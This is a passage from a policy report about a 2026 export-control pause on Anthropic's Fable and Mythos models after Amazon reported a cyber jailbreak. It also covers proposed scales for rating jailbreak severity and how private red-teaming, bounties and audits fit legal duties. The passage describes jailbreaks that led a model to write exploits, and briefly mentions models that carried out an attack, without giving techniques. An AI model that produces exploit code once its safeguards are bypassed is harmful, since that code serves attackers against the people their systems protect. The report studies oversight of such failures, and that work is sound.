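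An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos. If so, a small hole in Fable's safeguards could matter more than a large one in a weaker model's. Officials may also have thought it acceptable to go without Fable for a few days while they found out how large the hole was. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause, but only if the technique gave access to the model's most dangerous abilities, and neither Amazon nor the government published evidence that it did.

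Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision in Congress in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and named CAISI as the body that assesses models. Lutnick's letter came less than a day after Amazon's first call, so any evaluation of the jailbreak itself must have been quick, though government testers had already studied the model before its release.

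Some critics suspected other motives. Senator Mark Warner said that the administration had weakened other export controls and made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", CyberScoop reported. Anthropic told reporters that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations, according to Fortune (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't necessarily go through the multi-department review required for licence applications, and that this one had not. It was the first time the government had used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

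*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, raises several doubts about the order's legal basis. One of the provisions Lutnick cited covers uses by military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. But his order covered foreigners from every country, and he didn't explain which military use the models would serve. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

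It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology itself is released. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or source code. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

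The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on a huge number of its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's compiled code as an export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of copying a model shouldn't count as an export either. The government's case was probably stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

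On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department about what looked like "a significant new application of export control authorities", in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

Lutnick's letter also conflicted with the president's order, signed ten days earlier, which had ruled out mandatory licences for new models. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

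### How Fable came back

The government first let a limited group use Mythos again. In a letter dated 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of approved organisations and to the foreign employees of Anthropic and those organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable stayed under the controls.

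On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands. Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them proactively, according to a Reuters report carried by DW. Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July.

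The model returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too general to help an attacker. The figure covers only one technique, and Anthropic's announcement did not give the number of attempts behind it. Poireault (2026) repeated the figure in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* but attributed it to the company.

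Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI rated the old safeguards that highly, the department's need to restrict the model is less clear. But CAISI may have reached this view only after the controls began, and strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability that needs fixing.

Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figure suggests that it did block the technique, but her second prediction was right. The company admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that other American developers would now feel pressure to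 make their own safeguards too strict, while attackers could use foreign models. Organisations approved for Mythos could avoid the new restrictions, but most small organisations would never qualify.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power for tests, and quickly report significant jailbreaks. These promises resemble the voluntary arrangements in the executive order, although Anthropic announced them on the day the government lifted its controls.

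### How bad is a jailbreak?

When Amazon made its report, there was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a developer or government withdrew a model. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

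On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, CNAS proposed a process for handling jailbreak reports. CAISI and the NSA would receive the reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and judge how serious they were. Depending on the result, the government's response would range from asking for a fix, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to shutting off public access.

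After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level if it seems to understate the danger, but cannot lower it.

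The two proposals overlap a good deal:

| What the reviewer asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker gain? | Ability beyond existing tools | Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, including whether it was already available |
| How widely does it work? | Number of different targets and attack types | One request, one field or several fields |
| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate score | Single answers, conversations or long agent tasks |
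| How hard is it to use? | Effort and skill needed to turn it into an attack | No separate score |
| Who else could get it? | How easily attackers could find it | How many people could obtain or reproduce it |
| Who judges? | Not specified; Anthropic proposes to use it for its own responses | CAISI and the NSA |

The first question matters most in Anthropic's draft because a score of zero on it ends the scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

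By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would probably be CJS-0 too, since weaker models could do everything in the report. If officials were right that it unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, it would score near the top on the same question. A shared scale alone would therefore not have settled the dispute. Someone would still have had to measure what the jailbreak added, and Anthropic had an interest in a low score. The CNAS proposal handles this better because it assigns the measurement to government testers, although they would need enough staff to do it within days.

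Anthropic classes fixing simple or known flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk. But it puts writing exploits in a high-risk category that Fable is supposed to refuse. The exploit in Amazon's report seems to belong in that category, even if it was easy to write. Anthropic said on 30 June that every reported jailbreak of Fable was minor. That is hard to reconcile with Davies's description of "malicious responses", though outsiders can't check either statement without seeing the responses.

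In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria are close to Anthropic's, so developers seem to be converging on what to measure. FAR.AI took a different approach in July, publishing a minimum standard for safeguards alongside *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, and a company could meet it before anyone reported a jailbreak.

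These proposals may help a developer decide which reports to deal with first, but they don't bind the Commerce Department. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the officially voluntary route in the president's order.

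## Can private testing satisfy a legal duty?

Private testing can produce most of the evidence that current laws call for, but it rarely settles whether a developer has complied. The duty stays with the developer even when an outside firm does the testing. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 come closest to deciding compliance, but they only give an opinion, and a court would decide any dispute.

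Lawmakers are nevertheless relying more on these testers. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as a new class of professionals who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Most objections to private testing concern the testers' relationship with those companies.

### What each kind of test can count towards

| Private product | Duties it helps to meet | What it leaves open |
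|---|---|---|
| Internal red-team report | Adversarial testing under the EU's Article 55; risk summaries in American release reports; tests that the company's own framework promises | Nobody outside has checked it, and companies that signed the EU Code usually need independent evaluators too |
| Outside evaluation | Independent evaluation under the EU Code; disclosure of outside involvement in American release reports | It covers only the risks and model versions in the contract, and gives no opinion on compliance |
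| Bounty record | Supporting evidence that safeguards withstood attack | It contains no finding of compliance, and it covers only the harms that the bounty pays for |
| Compliance audit | The yearly audit in Illinois | The auditor may never attack the model |

One test can help a developer comply with several laws. SecureBio's pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which found weak refusals, could count under the EU Code as an independent evaluation of one of the four risks. OpenAI would still need evaluators for the other three (hacking, manipulation and loss of control), unless an exception applied. California law requires OpenAI to disclose how far outsiders took part. If the Illinois audit had already been compulsory, and OpenAI's framework had promised such a test, an auditor could have checked SecureBio's report and the record of the repair. None of this would show that the repaired model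 was safe enough, because none of these laws sets a required level of safety.

Bounties are the hardest product to use to satisfy a legal duty. A long period without a payout proves little by itself, so a successful bounty report may matter more legally. If a researcher reports a universal jailbreak and the company then publicly states that its safeguards have withstood every attack, the statement could violate California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the bounty record would be evidence against the company.

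A compliance audit can pass a company whose testing was inadequate. If a company promised expert red-teaming and hired two experts for an afternoon, an auditor might well conclude that it had kept its promise. A red team could also fail to break a model whose developer had ignored half of its own rules, so a regulator needs both kinds of check.

China comes closest to letting a private test satisfy a legal duty, because its numerical pass marks make private results much easier to use. The regulator still decides whether to register the service.

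### Why rely on private testers at all?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that with private auditors, the public would not have to trust companies to assess their own work or rely entirely on governments for expertise, staff and speed. Funding levels support the second point, since donors committed about seven times as much to METR in six months as CAISI receives in a year. Private testers have also negotiated access to unreleased models and built secure ways to handle them, which a new agency would have to do from scratch.

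Another argument is that technical rules go out of date. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told California legislators that requirements written into a statute risk becoming obsolete before they take effect, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026). The time UK AISI needed to jailbreak models rose from minutes to hours so quickly that a law requiring safeguards to survive an hour of expert attack would have gone from hard to meet to easy before most legislatures could amend it.

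This is a good reason to let experts update the tests, but not a reason to let the developer pick the experts. A regulator could appoint them, or choose them at random from a list, and they could still revise their methods every month.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

At present the developer makes most of the important choices. The Frontier Model Forum says its members bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the members decide which times and depths those are. Some contracts also let the developer approve what a tester publishes, and Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees the terms. Testers don't need a licence to sell red-teaming.

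A tester that refuses a developer's money may still need the developer's help. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR was using a model from the same family as the models that carried out the attack. Paying full price would have been a strange solution, because METR would have given $400,000 to the company it was investigating. A public fund could at least have kept the investigation from depending on free access from OpenAI.

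The lack of independent checks also weakens laws that depend on disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California is likely to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but its reasoning is sound, because an attorney general who sees only what a company discloses will usually learn of a violation from a whistleblower, a leak or a disaster. The group also quotes the expert report that preceded the law and used the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the available evidence.

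An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. The legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill.

### How financial auditors differ

Supporters of AI audits often point out that companies also pay the accountants who check their books. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. An audit isn't worthless just because the client pays for it, but American financial auditors work under controls that AI auditors mostly lack.

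Congress added many of those controls after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In the previous year, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise them. The board can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies.

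| | Audit of a US public company's accounts | AI audit in Illinois | Registered AI audit in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | A committee of independent directors | The developer | The company under audit |
| Permission to practise | State licence and registration with the PCAOB | None, but the auditor must show competence | State registration from 2029 |
| What the auditor checks against | Accounting rules shared by all companies | The law and the developer's own framework | State law, using recognised standards where they exist |
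| Who checks the auditor | The PCAOB, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for others | Nobody routinely | A state agency, which may investigate complaints |

The most important difference may be what auditors check against. Two companies that report a profit have measured it by the same rules, but two AI developers that follow their own frameworks may have promised very different things. Accountants who give opinions on subjects other than accounts also need criteria clear enough for another competent professional to apply consistently. They could probably confirm that a company ran a promised test before release, but would find it much harder to give an opinion on whether a risk was "unreasonable" unless someone first defined the word.

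Supervision doesn't guarantee good audits either. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those reviewed in 2024. Inspectors often choose difficult audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, and a weak audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. But these firms had a century of practice, shared rules and a regulator, and a new AI audit profession without them is unlikely to do better.

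An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat also offers evidence on who should pay. Industrial plants there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it didn't isolate the effect of payment. It also relied on a legal limit and on readings that a second person could check. AI regulators would need a similar standard and similarly checkable measurements before they could expect the same benefit.

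### What people said in Illinois

The trade groups that opposed Illinois's audit requirement argued that companies could not meet it. NetChoice (2026) told legislators in May that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, yet companies could face penalties of up to $3 million. It also objected to undefined terms such as "meaningful human oversight". In June, it asked the governor to veto the bill for much the same reason.

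Some legislators worried that the bill would let anyone audit AI models. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing in it to stop his "next-door neighbor" from becoming an auditor, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Amendments then set out who could carry out an audit and what it should include. A week later, Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet still warned that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

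OpenAI and Anthropic broke with the trade groups and endorsed the bill. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considered the objection that audits were premature to be weak, because the duty does not begin until 2028 and the law would encourage people to develop the necessary skills and methods. Supporters have a point, since few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. But the duty will take effect even if the new auditors are not yet competent. Companies will probably find somebody willing to sign a report, so the greater danger is that they will choose the least demanding auditor.

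The debate continued after the bill became law. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Chicago Tribune, 2026) argued that the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

The two developers want different things from a national system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June that powerful models must be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He compared the models to aircraft and wanted government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give evaluators the unredacted risk report and let them publish criticism of the company, as long as they left out confidential details.

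OpenAI also supports mandatory assessments but prefers that the federal government set the terms. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argued in August that states should not conduct highly technical reviews that federal experts could handle better. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published the next month, Lehane (2026) backed California's auditor bills as a stopgap and said that the recent jump in capabilities had changed OpenAI's mind about some of the state bills it now supported.

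Testing and auditing firms have an interest in laws that create work for them. The auditing firm Eticas, for example, supported SB 813 in California. Its view may still be right, but legislators should discount it much as they discount a trade group's claim that audits are impossible.

### Are there enough auditors?

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter. A rough calculation suggests that the field lacks skills and independence more than it lacks people.

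Suppose Illinois's law covers eight companies, and each yearly audit takes ten people three months. That comes to 240 person-months, or 20 full-time staff. Testing the models would take more people. If the same eight companies had all signed the EU Code and each released three major models a year, evaluators would have to test 24 models for four risks each. If testing one model for one risk took five people a month, the total would be 480 person-months, or 40 full-time staff. METR alone has 25 technical staff besides its leadership.

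All these inputs are guesses, but even if they are too low by a factor of three, the field would need fewer than 200 people. Finding the right people is harder, because a virologist can't do a hacker's work and several companies may release models in the same month. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms form consortia or subcontract so that no single firm has to master every subject.

Rules on independence further reduce the supply of auditors. Under California's new register, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not judge anything they materially designed for the client. A firm that wrote a developer's biology test could not then audit that test, although it might understand the test better than anyone. METR refuses payment from AI companies, so it would have to change its policy to take on an audit paid for by a developer.

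The large accounting firms have plenty of staff and long experience of checking procedures. Under California's rules, licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the register's requirements for independence and the contents of audit reports. However, many of these firms also sell technology advice, and most accountants know little about jailbreaks, so the firms would need to hire or borrow specialists from the same small pool.

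### Standards that auditors could use

Standards bodies have done more to set out how companies should manage AI than how safe a frontier model should be. In 2023, the international bodies ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and in 2025 they published rules for the firms that certify companies against it. A company could earn that certificate and still have a model that a competent red team could jailbreak in an hour. ISO and IEC have also started work on a red-teaming standard, as part of a series on testing AI.

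In the United States, NIST has circulated draft guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. CAISI followed in January 2026 with a draft on running automated benchmark tests of language models. Both are voluntary. European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk products such as medical and hiring software, so the Code of Practice serves in place of a formal standard for frontier models until Europe has one. The Frontier Model Forum says it plans to map its terms for outside assessment to those in existing standards, which would help auditors and developers use words like "verification" in the same way.

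California's agencies will have to work with these unfinished standards. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when expectations are defined. She called the California laws a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

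The Chamber of Commerce argued that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. This process produces standards that people trust, but a frontier model may be obsolete before the experts finish. One compromise would be to standardise the parts of testing that change slowly, such as conflict-of-interest rules, record-keeping and report contents, and let evaluators update the attacks and question sets.

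### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors report how much confidence each audit can support, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best that current practice achieves and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses internally.

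The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important. They may need ways to check that the model they are auditing is the one the company runs, and that nobody has edited the model's training records.

The scale would make some existing disputes easier to settle. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, with six people working inside the company, looks closer to the second level than a three-day test through an outside connection does, but both count as "third-party evaluation". A law could require a particular level rather than just an audit. The paper also proposes that audit findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, such as after a new model or a serious incident. This would be much better than a yearly report, since a developer may release several models before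 the next one is due.

A label alone would not stop auditors from exaggerating their level, so the paper also recommends a programme to accredit them and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. A nonprofit would draft the standards and discipline auditors, while government would give the standards final approval. The paper calls for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, which might gain from such a system, though licensing would also expose them to much closer inspection.

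### California's licensed verifiers

Under the original 2025 version of SB 813, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have protected developers from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* notes that the bill's sponsor, a group named Fathom, hoped to become one of these bodies. The Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers opposed the bill. The bill's author first reduced the protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then later removed the presumption too.

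Removing the legal shield was sensible. If a certificate gives developers immunity from lawsuits, they will look for the certifier that grants one most easily, and certifiers will compete to make certification easier.

A June 2026 version of SB 813 would have set up a seven-person commission to write a minimum standard and a more demanding one. The Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI. The final law, as given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), omits the commission and both standards. It requires a state agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Applicants must describe their staff, methods and benchmarks. The organizations can charge clients market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organizations over conflicts of interest, misleading reports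 or poor cybersecurity.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Still, a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois could choose one that California has vetted, and an insurer could ask a developer to use one.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework was adequate as well as whether the company had followed it. A federal centre would receive the results, refer possible violations to the attorney general and revoke the licences of bad verifiers. The bill would close most of the gaps in the Illinois audit, but Congress has not passed it.

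### Publicly funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that developers should not fund assessments on the government's classified hacking benchmark. The Defense Department would instead appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are private organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Those agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on the companies whose models they would assess. They also have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in cybersecurity.

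The centres would do the assessments, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal copies this division of work from FedRAMP, the programme that checks cloud services before federal agencies use them. In FedRAMP, the cloud company usually pays a private assessor, but the proposal would change who pays.

The federation concedes that another layer would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have government contracts. Its plan would make assessors independent of developers but not of the Defense Department, which is the centres' main customer and also buys AI. The centres' strength in cybersecurity also wouldn't help much with biology.

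### Building up evaluators under SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, argues that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. It recommends gathering evidence through SB 53 while California strengthens its evaluators and makes sure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

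One choice it identifies, how detailed a company's safety framework has to be, directly affects auditors. An auditor can easily verify a promise to give two outside teams 20 working days with the final safeguards, but can check almost nothing in a promise to "conduct appropriate testing." California could therefore make audits more useful before it requires any by pressing companies to be specific, as long as doing so doesn't give them a reason to promise less.

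The careers of the report's contributors show how small this field is. Since working on it, one co-author has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another co-author has moved to the California office that receives developers' confidential risk summaries. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. An early version of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. A waiting period would protect their independence, though it might put off some of the few people qualified to do the work.
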